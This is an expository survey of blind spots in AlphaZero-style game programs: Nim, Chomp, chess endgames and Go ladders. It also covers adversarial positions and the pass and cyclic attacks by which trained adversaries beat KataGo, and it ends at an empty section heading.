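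It is also unclear how much the results depend on the choice of network. An LSTM processes the heaps in order and has to learn that their order doesn't matter in Nim. Zhou and Riis suggest trying networks that ignore order, and *NIM*, an online demonstration of later work by Riis, reports better learning when the network is also given the previous position. Zhou and Riis describe their aim as diagnosing a difficulty, and they don't claim to have proved that an AlphaZero-style program can't master Nim.

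### Connect Four and Chomp

Kong and colleagues' Connect Four program did worse on random positions than in its own games. They tested the same method on a second game, Chomp. Players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular grid and removing it, together with everything below it and to its right. The top left square is poisoned, and whoever takes it loses.

Chomp is an impartial game, and Sprague and Grundy proved that every position in such a game is equivalent to a single Nim heap. The size of that heap, called the position's Grundy number, is the smallest non-negative integer that isn't the Grundy number of any position reachable in one move. A position with Grundy number 0 is lost for the player to move. Kong and colleagues wrote a solver that computes these numbers, and they scored the game-playing program only in won positions, because no move is better than another in a lost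 one.

These are the results for the plain AlphaZero version, without the extra inputs and solver-based training that they also tried:

| Game | Best moves in its own full games | Best moves in random positions |
|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 78.5% (1,700 of 2,165) | 58.9% (33 of 56) |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | 60.9% (487 of 800) | 50.0% (17 of 34) |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | 47.4% (484 of 1,021) | 40.0% (14 of 35) |

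The program made at least one mistake in every one of its 60 full games in each setting. On both of these Chomp boards, its opening move was wrong every time, and its play became reliably correct only when few squares were left. In Connect Four, the first mistake came on average within the first two moves. In one game that Kong and colleagues print in full, the program opens near the edge instead of in the centre column, which is the correct opening, and this lets the opponent force a win.

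The expected drop from full games to random positions appears in all three rows, but for Chomp it is too small to mean much. With 34 or 35 positions, the margin of error is about 17 points either way.

By contrast, in example games on square 9 × 9 and 10 × 10 boards, the same kind of program made the correct move on every winning turn. Kong and colleagues use these games to check that their code works, but the moves also show why the task was easy. The program first takes the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, leaving only the top row and the left column. These two arms are equally long, and the program copies each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. It can win this way without being able to judge an ordinary Chomp position. This plan fails on a 9 × 10 board, where the arms have different lengths.

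By Zhou and Riis's definitions, the program is neither an expert nor a champion in Connect Four or on the rectangular Chomp boards, because it gives up a winning position in the opening. Kong and colleagues describe its play as strong, but their figures measure agreement with a solver, and they report no matches against outside opponents. The program may have needed more training. It played 7,000 games per run for Chomp and 14,000 for Connect Four, compared with millions for KataGo. Kong and colleagues caution against extending the results beyond these two games and say they haven't isolated the cause.

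### Positions that Leela Chess Zero gets wrong

Researchers can test a full-size program in chess. Zhou and Riis examined a highly trained version of Leela Chess Zero that has a larger network than the original AlphaZero.

In one chess position, built to behave like a small game of Nim, Leela's policy network gave 50.4% to a losing pawn move and 20.7% to the winning one. Its value network judged the winning move correctly, and the search found it after a few visits. In another position, White can force checkmate in two moves by giving up the queen. The policy network preferred a different move, but the search corrected it within 15 visits. Errors like these do not hurt the program's results in a real game.

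In a third position, from a game between Leela and the conventional engine Stockfish, White could force checkmate in five moves, but Leela had not found the sequence after more than a million visits. Zhou and Riis say that conventional engines, which search the possible replies systematically, would typically find such a mate almost at once. They attribute the failure to poor guidance from the policy network. Yet that network ranked the correct first move second, at 16.5%, so the search should have visited it many times. The network more likely gave poor guidance at a later move in the sequence.

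Endgame tablebases can be used to measure how common such errors are in chess endgames, which hand-picked positions can't show. A tablebase lists the correct result for every position with up to a certain number of pieces, counting both kings. Programmers compute it backwards from checkmate, so it doesn't depend on fallible judgement. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2021) compared Leela's moves with the tablebases for three and four pieces. They counted the errors of a strong version and an intermediate one, each with its full search and with the policy network alone. They describe several types of error, and Haque's thesis of the same title extends the comparison to five pieces.

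Mistakes in tablebase positions are harder to excuse than mistakes in Nim, because the network is large, its training was long, and most endgames don't depend on parity. But a tablebase covers only a tiny fraction of chess positions, and many of those it covers would rarely come up in a game between strong players.

### An earlier case with a simpler rule

*Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?* (Raghu, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) predates the work on Nim and studies a game whose correct strategy is far easier for a network to represent than parity. An attacker has pieces on a ladder of levels numbered from 0 to *K* and wins by getting one to the top. On each turn the attacker divides the pieces into two sets, *A* and *B*. The defender destroys one set, and every piece in the other moves up a level.

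A piece at level *i* counts for 2<sup>−(*K*−*i*)</sup>, which is its chance of reaching the top if the defender chooses at random every time. With *n*<sub>i</sub> pieces at level *i*, the total is

$$\phi = \sum_{i=0}^{K} n_i \, 2^{-(K-i)}$$

If φ, the total value of the pieces, is below 1, the defender can always win by destroying whichever set has the larger total. The surviving set then has a total below ½. Moving up one level doubles the value of each piece, so the new total is still below 1. A piece at the top would be worth 1 by itself, so no piece ever gets there.

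The correct rule is a weighted sum, so a network with no hidden layers can express it. But Raghu and colleagues found that two of their three training methods struggled to learn it with such a network on the harder settings, and that deeper networks did better.

They then trained defenders against an attacker that played perfectly and tested them against a weaker one. The perfect attacker divides its pieces into sets as equal as possible. The weaker one makes uneven sets, which should make the right choice more obvious. The defenders did noticeably worse against the weaker attacker, probably because they had seen few uneven sets in training. Some defenders, when offered a set with one piece and an empty set, sometimes destroyed the empty one, and did so more often on taller ladders.

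In this game, defenders trained alongside a learning attacker handled uneven sets better than those trained against the fixed perfect attacker. The narrow range of situations in the fixed attacker's games seems to have caused the weakness. These results therefore don't support a general claim that self-play creates blind spots.

In another experiment, they recorded the positions that a defender met in training and taught a second network the correct choice in each one. The second network chose correctly more often than the defender trained by play, but it won fewer games and made more of the mistakes that turn a won position into a lost one. A score of 60% or 80% correct moves is therefore a poor measure of playing strength unless we know which mistakes make up the rest.

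### How far the results apply to Go

The accuracy figures themselves don't carry over to Go. The Nim and Chomp agents were small and had little training by KataGo's standards, and the Nim agent failed almost completely with seven heaps. KataGo plainly isn't guessing at random. Go positions contain a lot of partial evidence, such as a group with plenty of space around it, which usually points towards the right answer. *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026), Queen Mary University of London's announcement of the Nim paper, similarly acknowledges that the results don't diminish what self-play has achieved in chess and Go.

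A score on random positions also doesn't distinguish errors in positions that no sensible game would reach from errors in positions that an opponent can bring about, such as the five-heap position after a single odd opening move.

In Go, too, such an error can lie one move away from the games a program usually plays. Even a large search may not correct it, because the same network guides the search.

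Zhou and Riis suspect that in some games a champion has to be an expert, and Go may be one of them. On the board with the heap of 2, the agent can end all complications with its first move, but a Go player can't do that on a board of 361 points when the opponent chooses half the moves. KataGo has lost games that began from the normal empty board, which suggests that it isn't a champion in the strict sense, only in the everyday sense of a player who beats other strong players.

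Researchers have no solver for the full board, so they have to look for KataGo's errors in positions where the right answer is certain for another reason, such as when one side can capture a group whatever the other side does.

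## Go positions that strong programs misread

A blind spot is a class of legal positions that an otherwise strong program systematically misjudges. Unlike an ordinary mistake, the error recurs across positions that share a recognisable feature, and a weaker player can see the right answer.

The last condition rules out positions that are merely hard. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that AlphaZero-like programs have not definitively solved a notorious problem in the book *Igo Hatsuyoron*. An ordinary amateur couldn't correct them, though. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, in discussing earlier searches for weaknesses in Go programs. In some famous tactical problems, the policy network gives the best move a probability of almost zero,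 but the move it rates highest looks reasonable to amateurs too.

### Ladders

Ladders, which human players learn early, meet all three conditions. AlphaGo Zero taught itself life and death, standard corner sequences and much else, but it understood ladders only much later in training, which surprised Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, 2017).

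The difficulty starts with the convolutional networks that AlphaGo Zero and its imitators use, in which each layer updates every point from the three-by-three square around it. Information therefore moves one point per layer, while the stone that decides a ladder may be on the other side of the board. The largest Leela Zero network has enough layers to cover that distance. It has 40 blocks of two such layers each, so information can cross all 19 lines in nine blocks. But the network also has to determine where the chase will go and whether a stone near that path lets the defender escape, which can change if the stone moves by one point.

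Tree search could in principle determine whether the ladder works by playing it out, but the line is very long. *How LZ reads out ladders*, an amateur's study of Leela Zero by xela, estimates that reading a ladder can take about 60 moves. If 90% of the visits follow the ladder at each step, only about three of 1,600 visits (1,600 × 0.9⁶⁰) reach the end. If 80% follow it, the search needs about 650,000 visits to get there once. Until then, its evaluation of the ladder comes from the network's estimates of unfinished positions.

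ELF OpenGo's developers tested their network throughout training on the decisive position from each of 100 games with ladders, which their prototype had played on a server for Go programs. The error rate rose and fell instead of declining steadily. Increasing the search from 1,600 to 6,400 visits a move helped, but the program still made mistakes. Facebook (2019) concluded that the system never fully masters ladders. In the prototype's earlier matches against professionals, its estimated chances of winning sometimes dropped suddenly, which the developers traced to weaknesses such as ladders. It still won all 20 games, so these weaknesses didn't show in the score.

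The Economist's *The latest AI can work things out without being taught* attributed AlphaGo Zero's slow progress with ladders to an inability to extrapolate, saying that a novice soon notices the repeating pattern, whereas the program tries moves half at random. ELF OpenGo's developers similarly suspected that convolutional networks memorise particular situations because their design doesn't suit ladders.

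A later study of Leela Zero's internals, *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, suggests that the network does learn part of a rule. The researchers made 50 pairs of boards that differed only in whether one of the defender's stones blocked the ladder's path. The policy network gave the next attacking move a typical probability of 39.7% without the blocking stone and 3.4% with it. The researchers then copied one grid of internal values, with one number per board point, from the blocked board into the network's first five blocks while it processed the unblocked board. This moved the network's preference about 80% of the way to its preference on the blocked board.

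The network recognised the simplest ladders within a few blocks, but it used separate mechanisms for the four diagonal directions, which a person would treat as one idea. The test also included only single blocking stones, while real blocking arrangements can be much more complicated. A rule such as "look for a friendly stone on this diagonal" would pass all 50 pairs and still fail in many games.

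*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) found that the problem had persisted. The researchers froze two trained Go networks and added a small output that learned to predict whether the defender would escape a ladder. This output couldn't read a ladder by itself, so it could succeed only if the network already held the relevant information. They tested it on 166,500 ladders, and the result agreed with ELF OpenGo's finding that AlphaZero-like programs struggle to recognise ladders fully.

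Leela Zero's users ran into these errors in play. In *Leela Zero Stuck* (2018), a thread on the Go forum Life in 19x19, one user reported that the program had trouble with ladders against a human opponent. Another expected it to learn from self-play to avoid ladders it couldn't judge. Bill Spight, a regular contributor, suggested "mutual blindness", a mistake that both sides of self-play share.

At least one user has reported KataGo misreading a ladder, although the program receives the answer to many ladders as an input and Wang and colleagues describe the issue as solved there. The opening post of *KataGo Ladder Blindness* (2021) describes a position from a game against Leela Zero in which KataGo networks, even with a large search, entered a sequence without detecting in time that the ladder in it would fail. The user had waited about six months to see whether further training would fix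 this, and it hadn't. One possible reason is that the input covers only ladders that exist in the position under evaluation, not ones that will arise several moves later. A single position doesn't show how common such cases are.

### Miscounted liberties

Programs also miss captures that require little reading ahead. Wang and colleagues, drawing on discussions with KataGo's creator, David Wu, list known cases in which a program didn't notice that one side could capture a group on the next move or the one after. The groups were very large and the situations slightly unusual, but an intermediate player would have judged them correctly. KataGo takes liberty counts as inputs, which reduces the problem.

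Leela Zero has no such input. A commenter on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* recalls positions in which the program couldn't detect that a large group was in atari, or that a particular move would put it in atari. The commenter infers that networks learn layers of rules of thumb that nearly always work, but no general method of counting.

Strong play may even favour estimating how many moves the opponent realistically needs to capture a group over counting the group's liberties. The number of moves is what matters in a fight, and the two can differ. For example, a group may have two liberties, one inside an eye and the other at a point where an attacking stone would itself be captured. If the attacker first has to make a protective connection, the capture takes three moves. A network that estimates the number of moves will play well in ordinary fights, but its estimate may be far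 off for a huge group of an unfamiliar shape.

More search doesn't always correct the estimate. In *Is it so hard for LZ to understand this?*, another forum thread, a user describes a handicap game against the program PhoenixGo in which Leela Zero estimated its chances at up to 90%. It had missed the danger of filling one of its own group's liberties, and it still didn't find the problem when the user raised the search to 10,000 playouts.

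### Game 4 and rare openings

AlphaGo's best-known misreading, which is harder to classify, came in the fourth game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. At move 78, Lee, playing White, wedged a stone between black stones in the centre. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote during the game that AlphaGo's mistake was its reply at move 79, but that its value network still put its chance of winning at about 70% then. The estimate fell sharply only around move 87. AlphaGo then played several odd moves and lost.

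The eight-move delay shows that AlphaGo had badly misjudged the position. But Lee's move also surprised professional commentators, so a weaker player wouldn't have corrected the error. DeepMind never released the program, so outsiders couldn't check whether it misread similar positions. The public evidence doesn't establish whether a blind spot caused the mistake.

Rare opening sequences are another borderline case. A joseki is a standard sequence of moves in a corner, and one of the most complicated is the "flying dagger", associated with the Chinese professional Mi Yuting. In some of its variations, a player must find unusual moves to avoid falling behind. Wang and colleagues report that programs misplayed some of these variations, that KataGo improved after its developers added a large collection of them to its training, and that other programs still played some poorly. These errors recur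 and form a recognisable class, but an amateur who knows the right move has probably memorised it from a stronger player's analysis and couldn't have worked it out at the board.

Wang and colleagues also mention mirror Go, in which one player copies the other's moves on the opposite side of the board. This strategy doesn't usually appear in self-play, and it occasionally beats a program. It isn't reliable, because an ordinary good move usually happens to break the symmetry during a long game.

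### A position built by hand

Researchers can test for a blind spot by constructing a position whose answer is obvious, rather than waiting for the blind spot to appear in a game. Wang and colleagues drew one in which Black's stones form several separate columns, and Black wins by joining them all to surround a large white group. Two empty points lie between neighbouring columns, so whenever White takes one, Black can connect the columns by taking the other. If White plays elsewhere, Black can join any two neighbouring columns.

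A beginner could follow this plan, but when KataGo played both sides from this position, Black lost 40% of the games. Wang and colleagues suggest that the position is difficult because Black must answer correctly every time over a long sequence. To use invented numbers, if Black needed ten correct replies and had a 5% chance of missing each one, it would fail in 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of games. The real error rate per move may vary a good deal.

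The position looks nothing like one from an ordinary game. It shows that KataGo can fail to carry out a simple plan, but it doesn't show how different from ordinary play a position must be to cause such a failure.

### Adding stones that change nothing

Lan and colleagues came closer to ordinary play by starting from real game records and changing them as little as possible. They added stones inside territory that one side already controlled, where an extra stone normally wastes a turn. In the one-stone version, one side adds a stone and the other passes. In the two-stone version, each side adds one. In both versions, the same player is to move as before, and the best move should not change.

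In one example, Black can kill a group of white stones by playing at E1, and KataGo finds this move. When two irrelevant stones are added, KataGo with 50 visits plays at E11 instead, which saves four black stones but lets the much more valuable white group live. The policy network now gives E1 such a low probability that the search doesn't reveal how good it is.

To certify that the added stones hadn't changed the right answer, Lan and colleagues used a stronger player as an examiner: KataGo's 40-block network with 800 visits a move. Let *V(s)* be the examiner's estimate, from 0 to 1, that the player to move wins from the original position *s*, and let *s′* be the changed position. They accepted a change only if

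$$|V(s) - V(s')| \le 0.1$$

The two-stone version also had a separate test for each stone, which required that playing it make no more than this much difference compared with passing.

The examiner might of course be misled by the same stones, especially when the program under test was another KataGo. Lan and colleagues therefore gave it a hint. They played the best move from the original position, *a*\*, on the changed board, had the examiner evaluate the result, and used whichever estimate was better for the player to move:

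$$\max\bigl(V(s'),\ 1 - V(s' \text{ after } a^*)\bigr)$$

The subtraction is needed because the opponent moves next after *a*\*. If the examiner had overlooked *a*\* on the changed board, this step forced it to evaluate that move.

They counted two kinds of failure. In a value failure, the program's estimate was within 0.15 of the examiner's on the original board but at least 0.5 away on the changed one. In a move failure, the program played a good move on the original board but played one on the changed board that lowered its winning chances by at least 0.5. The original move also had to remain good after the change, and the new move had to be bad on both boards. Some trials used a stricter threshold of 0.7.

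The algorithm searched for failures backwards from the end of each game. If an extra stone at some point matters late in the game, it usually mattered earlier too, so the algorithm could skip that point in earlier positions. It also ran the slow examiner only when the program's answer already looked wrong, which eliminated more than 99% of the candidates. This usually made the search over a hundred times faster than checking everything.

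Lan and colleagues applied the method to 99 games between professionals, between programs, and between the two. These are the shares of games in which they found at least one failure at the 0.7 threshold, with the programs' networks playing without search:

| Program | Value failure, one stone | Value failure, up to two stones | Move failure, one stone | Move failure, up to two stones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
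| KataGo | 86% | 94% | 55% | 82% |
| Leela Zero | 70% | 84% | 75% | 93% |
| ELF OpenGo | 65% | 87% | 77% | 88% |
| CGI | 100% | 100% | 75% | 89% |

KataGo, by far the strongest of the four programs, was the hardest to push into a bad move, but its value estimates were easier to distort than those of Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

In these percentages, a game counts as a success for the method if any one of its roughly 600,000 candidate changed positions produces a failure. Against KataGo's policy network, the search made about 232,000 evaluations per game on average, so failures are rare among the changed positions even though nearly every game has at least one.

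With tree search, KataGo did better. Lan and colleagues tested it on 19 of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games at the 0.5 threshold:

| Visits per move | Move failure, one stone | Move failure, up to two stones | Value failure, up to two stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% | 89% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% | 58% |

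A very small search was slightly worse than none in the one-stone test. At 50 visits, the one-stone method found a losing move in only four of the 19 games, while the two-stone method found one in 13. Lan and colleagues call 50 visits superhuman, based on results for another program, DeepMind's MuZero. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo at 50 visits is somewhere between a top-500 player and superhuman. Failures also fell sharply between 25 and 50 visits, so it is unclear how many would remain at the thousands of visits that people use for serious analysis.

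Failures were also harder to find in lopsided games, probably because the winner was too obvious for a small change to cause an error. The one-stone method found no losing move in any of the 20 games where the weaker side had searched only five positions per move.

Lan and colleagues showed three amateurs 100 randomly chosen examples to check that the errors were as obvious as the researchers had claimed. The amateurs quickly agreed that the added stones were irrelevant in 90% of the examples, and accepted the rest after more thought and discussion. They could confirm every losing move when the program had played without search, but only 70% when it had searched, because search avoids the crudest errors.

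The amateurs had an advantage because they saw the original position and the program's move there, and checking that a known move still works is easier than finding it. The study therefore shows that amateurs can verify most of the errors, but not that they would have played the right move themselves.

Lan and colleagues found the same kind of failure in NoGo, a game played on a Go board in which captures are illegal. Their program had won all 1,000 of its games against a conventional search program. But in 10 of its 20 self-play games, they found a way to alter a position so that its network made a losing move, which the weaker search program could identify as wrong.

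### The objection from an impossible history

Wang and colleagues object that the changed positions are unrealistic. Go networks receive recent moves as well as the current stones, and the altered history implies that KataGo has just chosen to waste a turn. An opponent who could force KataGo to play a particular move would not need subtle stones, because they could make it resign.

This is correct as a point about winning games, and Lan and colleagues concede that they have no systematic way to steer a program into these positions. An opponent can waste their own turn but can't make KataGo waste one. The success rates therefore don't measure how often KataGo would lose to a real opponent.

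The positions are still legal, and which groups live depends on the stones on the board, almost regardless of the order in which they were played (ko is the main exception). A player who understood the position would find E1 whatever the history. Lan and colleagues found that the networks rely too heavily on the last move. When the history listed White's move at E3, close to the key point, as the most recent, KataGo's network again chose E1, without any search.

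They also tried averaging the network's proposals over the real history and a reordered one. The one-stone success rate against KataGo's network fell from 84% to 58%, and the two-stone rate from 100% to 89%. Misleading history clearly contributes to the errors, but how much is uncertain because the average still includes proposals based on that history.

KataGo's judgement of an urgent local fight can depend on where the last move was played. In ordinary games the most urgent move is often near the last one, so a network that favours nearby points is usually right.

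### Rotated and mirrored positions

Rotating or reflecting a Go board gives eight versions of a position, all with the same value, so no examiner has to confirm that they are equivalent. A program should evaluate them all alike, but convolutional networks are not guaranteed to do so. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* reports that Leela Zero stores information about passing along the top edge of its internal board, and that activity three rows from the bottom also affects it. The paper predicted that the program would give passing a higher probability in one orientation of an artificial position than in the others. The probability was two to three times higher in that orientation, although the other proposed moves looked nearly the same.

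A tester can't rotate most chess positions, because pawns move in only one direction, but can rotate and reflect those without pawns or castling rights. Any position also keeps its value if the tester flips the board and swaps both the colours and the side to move. Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr ran tests of this kind on Leela Chess Zero in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) and found equivalent boards to which the engine gave opposing evaluations.

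A disagreement proves an error even if nobody knows the right answer. If the true value is *v*\* and the program's estimates for two equivalent positions are *v*₁ and *v*₂, then

$$|v_1 - v^*| + |v_2 - v^*| \ge |v_1 - v_2|$$

so at least one estimate is wrong by half the difference or more. Estimates of +0.6 and −0.6 imply an error of at least 0.6 somewhere. Agreement proves much less, because a network that takes every very large group to be safe will make the same mistake in all eight orientations.

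## How weak players beat KataGo: the pass attack and the cyclic attack

Testing KataGo on an altered board can show that it misjudges a position, but not that an opponent could reach that position in a game. Wang and colleagues set out to win whole games from the empty board, using only legal moves. They trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, the victim.

### Measuring the worst case

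In game theory, a best response to a player is the strategy that does best against that particular player, however badly it does against everyone else. A player's exploitability is how much worse it does against a best response than perfect play on both sides would allow. In the terms of Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, the exploitability of a player π is

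$$\delta(\pi) = v^* - \min_{\pi'} v(\pi, \pi')$$

where *v*(π, π′) is π's average result against an opponent π′, and *v*\* is the result when both sides play perfectly.

Suppose a win counts 1 and a loss 0. With a fractional komi, Go has no draws, so one colour always wins under perfect play, and *v*\* averages ½ over the two colours. If an opponent plays half its games with each colour and wins a share *w* of them all, π scores 1 − *w* on average. Averaged over the colours, π's exploitability is therefore at least ½ − (1 − *w*) = *w* − ½, and at most ½.

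Ordinary matches can badly underestimate how much an agent would lose to a best response, the strategy that wins the most against it. Timbers and colleagues trained an agent for Leduc poker, a miniature version of poker. A near-perfect player won 0.72 per game from the agent, but a best response would have won about 2.4, slightly more than a best response would win from a player who acts at random.

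Exploitability is a crude measure. A strong chess program with a single losing line is as exploitable as one that always resigns, because a best response beats both every time. Timbers and colleagues therefore also suggest measuring how much training an opponent needs to find the winning strategy.

Training can approximate a best response in Go, which nobody can compute exactly. Once the victim's way of choosing moves is fixed, the adversary can treat the victim's replies as part of the environment, which turns the two-player game into an ordinary single-agent reinforcement-learning problem. Every win by the adversary sets a lower bound on how exploitable the victim is. If the adversary fails, the victim may still have weaknesses that the training didn't find.

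Testing against an adversary can find both rare errors and errors the victim shares with its training data, which an i.i.d. test misses. The adversary can repeatedly reach positions that self-play almost never reaches, and it wins by capturing a group even if the victim's training data record that group as safe.

### From simulated robots to Go

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) introduced this kind of attack with simulated robots that had learned by self-play. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. An ordinary trained blocker won 47% of the time. The adversarial blocker trained for less than 3% as many time steps as the runner. It fell to the ground, never stood up, and won 86% of the time.

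The adversary won because the runner reacted badly to seeing it. When the researchers replaced the runner's information about its opponent's position with fixed, typical values, the runner beat the adversary 99% of the time. But it then lost to the ordinary blocker 78% of the time, because it couldn't see where the blocker was. Gleave and colleagues call these relationships non-transitive, meaning that no single ranking from strongest to weakest can explain the results.

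Unfamiliar behaviour alone wasn't enough to win. An opponent that moved at random and one that lay limp each won less than 1% of the time in this game and in sumo wrestling, although they did better in a penalty shoot-out. A developer who tested the runner against random opponents, however many, would have found almost nothing wrong.

The robots didn't look ahead, but a Go program with tree search may notice a trap in time. Timbers and colleagues addressed this with a method called approximate best response, in which the adversary runs its own tree search that also draws on the victim's policy. In small games where the best response is known, the method usually found most of the available winnings. But against a poker player that always called, it found only 69%, so its results can understate a weakness considerably.

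Wang and colleagues report that this method won 90% of Go games against a copy of AlphaZero playing without search, and 65% when the copy used 800 visits. They had no access to the copy and could estimate its strength only indirectly. Their estimates at 800 visits range from the level of a top-300 human to slightly better than the best human, so it was unclear whether the method would work against a program well above human level.

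### How the adversary trains

Wang and colleagues developed a similar method for KataGo. In normal self-play, the search uses the program's own network to predict the opponent's replies. That would be a poor guide here, because the adversary needs traps that KataGo falls into, even if most players would avoid them. So at each of KataGo's turns, the adversary's search draws a move from KataGo's policy network instead. This requires running KataGo's network on positions the adversary chooses, which anyone with a downloaded copy can do. The search doesn't use the network's internal parameters.

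The adversary's search simulates KataGo's replies as if KataGo moved without searching. Running KataGo's full search for every simulated reply would be more accurate, but it multiplies the computation by KataGo's search budget, so Wang and colleagues used the faster method for training. They trained the adversary only on its own turns, because training on KataGo's turns would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

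The adversary's network had six blocks, compared with 40 in the strongest KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked, and started with random parameters. It trained first against earlier, weaker KataGo networks, because it would have lost nearly every game to the strongest one and learned slowly. When it won more than half its games, it moved on to the next opponent. For the cyclic attack, the researchers then raised the final victim's search in steps from one visit to 131,072, requiring a 75% win rate at most steps.

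### The pass attack

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the strongest KataGo network of the time, which was playing without search. It secures one corner and leaves KataGo the rest of the board, apart from a few scattered stones that a human player would call dead. KataGo then passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends.

Under Tromp-Taylor rules, empty areas that touch both colours count for neither player, so the adversary's scattered stones deprive KataGo of most of its territory. The adversary wins because its own corner contains no KataGo stones and counts in full.

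In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247, and won the three in which it did not pass. After KataGo's last move before the game ended, its value network always put its chance of winning above 99.5%. The network also predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, when KataGo was one move away from losing by about 86.

A commenter on *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, a forum thread about the first version of the work, objected that KataGo would have won under the rules people use, because human players would have removed the scattered stones as dead. The commenter later added that the issue was less clear than it had first seemed.

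Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under the rules it had trained on and was set to follow. The network receives the scoring rules as an input, and this version of Tromp-Taylor was at least as common in training as any other setting. The researchers had turned off KataGo's optional features for human-style play, including one that encourages passing when the game seems over.

The reply shows that KataGo made a real error in scoring. But KataGo was right that the scattered stones could not survive if play continued. The pass attack therefore reveals little about whether KataGo can tell live groups from dead ones, and the objection is fair on that point.

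A small amount of search also defeats the attack. When KataGo searched with eight visits, the adversary won 15% of games, or 88% if it ran KataGo's full search to predict KataGo's replies. With 32 visits, KataGo no longer lost. Even very crude opponents could beat KataGo when it played without search. One that played random moves around the edge won 45% of its games as White against the same network. Against an earlier network, both this opponent and one that played random moves anywhere won every game.

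To block the pass attack, Wang and colleagues forbade KataGo to pass while it had a legal move outside its own pass-alive territory. The adversary then lost all 1,600 games. The patched KataGo was nearly as strong as before, winning 461 of 1,000 games against the original at 2,048 visits a move.

The patch also created a new weakness. In a seki, the correct choice is often to pass, but the patched program had to play there. One adversary learned to set up such positions and beat the patched KataGo consistently, but it lost to the unpatched version.

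### The cyclic attack

When Wang and colleagues trained another adversary against the patched version, it found a strategy that did not depend on passing. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large group that closes into a ring, then surrounds the ring and captures it. Here is a simplified, invented example, with X for KataGo and O for the adversary:

```
.  O  O  O  O  a  O  O  .
O  X  X  X  X  X  X  X  O
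O  X  O  O  O  O  O  X  O
O  X  O  .  O  .  O  X  O
O  X  O  O  O  O  O  X  O
O  X  X  X  X  X  X  X  O
.  O  O  O  b  O  O  O  .
```

The white group in the middle has two eyes, so Black can't capture it. Suppose White's outer stones are also safe and White holds the points just beyond *a* and *b*. The black ring then has no eyes and only two liberties, *a* and *b*. White can fill both and capture all 20 stones, and Black can't stop this. KataGo tends to treat large rings as safe even when they are in this kind of danger.

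An expert player on the research team went through one game in detail. KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits a move:

- By move 10, the adversary has played several poor moves, and KataGo puts its own chance of winning above 90%. A strong human would also have a large advantage here.
- At move 20, the adversary starts a small square group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards this group is dead. Elsewhere, the adversary plays mostly near the edges, which leaves the centre to KataGo.
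- At move 74, the adversary begins using the apparently dead stones to surround KataGo's stones in the upper left. Over the next hundred or so moves, KataGo's group loops around and connects to itself, and the adversary gradually closes in from outside.
- Until move 189, KataGo can still save the ring with a simple move and win by a huge margin. The expert thought that even someone who had played for only a few months might find such a move. KataGo plays elsewhere, and the adversary's move 189 makes the capture unavoidable.
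- Play continues for another 109 moves, but KataGo has no way to recover.

In games like this, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the adversary captures the ring, long after KataGo could have saved it.

Wang and colleagues also measured the error of these forecasts with the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln *p* when the program gave probability *p* to the actual result. The loss is 0.69 for an even forecast and 4.6 for one that gave the eventual winner a 1% chance. KataGo used 4,096 visits in this test. In the games it lost, its forecast error was above the self-play level for most of the game and came close to that level only about 40 to 50 moves before the end. The adversary's forecasts changed more slowly and were less confident.

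The final scores were usually lopsided. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, lists ten games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight of them, seven by more than 100 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5 points. The adversary gives up most of the board to get KataGo to build a large ring, so it has little left if the capture fails.

Some of KataGo's wins were also lucky. The expert examined ten games that the adversary lost. In each, the adversary had set up a ring that was complete or one stone short. In four games, the adversary could have captured the ring immediately or by its next turn, but it let KataGo escape. In the other six, KataGo broke out, usually with moves that would also be natural for a player finishing off a won game. KataGo may therefore have survived without recognising the danger.

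### Win rates at different search budgets

The adversary used 600 visits a move in all these matches:

| KataGo version | KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Original | No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Original | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

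If the adversary played each colour equally often, a win rate of 95.7% means the patched KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.457, out of a maximum of 0.5. The win rate at 10 million visits is less certain because it comes from only 50 games, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. To finish those games reasonably quickly, KataGo also ran 1,024 search threads in parallel, which tends to weaken its play for a given number of visits. Even so, this was far more search than people normally use. At 10 million visits, one move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

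More search helps KataGo. The expert chose ten positions from games against an earlier version of the adversary. In each position, KataGo had its last chance to win but missed it with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them.

The fully trained adversary's traps took longer to play out. In a sample of games against KataGo at 10 million visits, the capture came about 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to prevent it, compared with 6.4 when the earlier adversary played KataGo with less search. Wang and colleagues also took five games that KataGo had lost using a million visits a move and gave it a billion visits at the last position it could have won, but it still chose a losing move every time.

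Extra search did not help the adversary in the same way. It did best with 128 to 600 visits, and more than 600 brought no improvement. This suggests that it was not winning by reading further ahead, since more search should then have helped it.

### What the attacks cost

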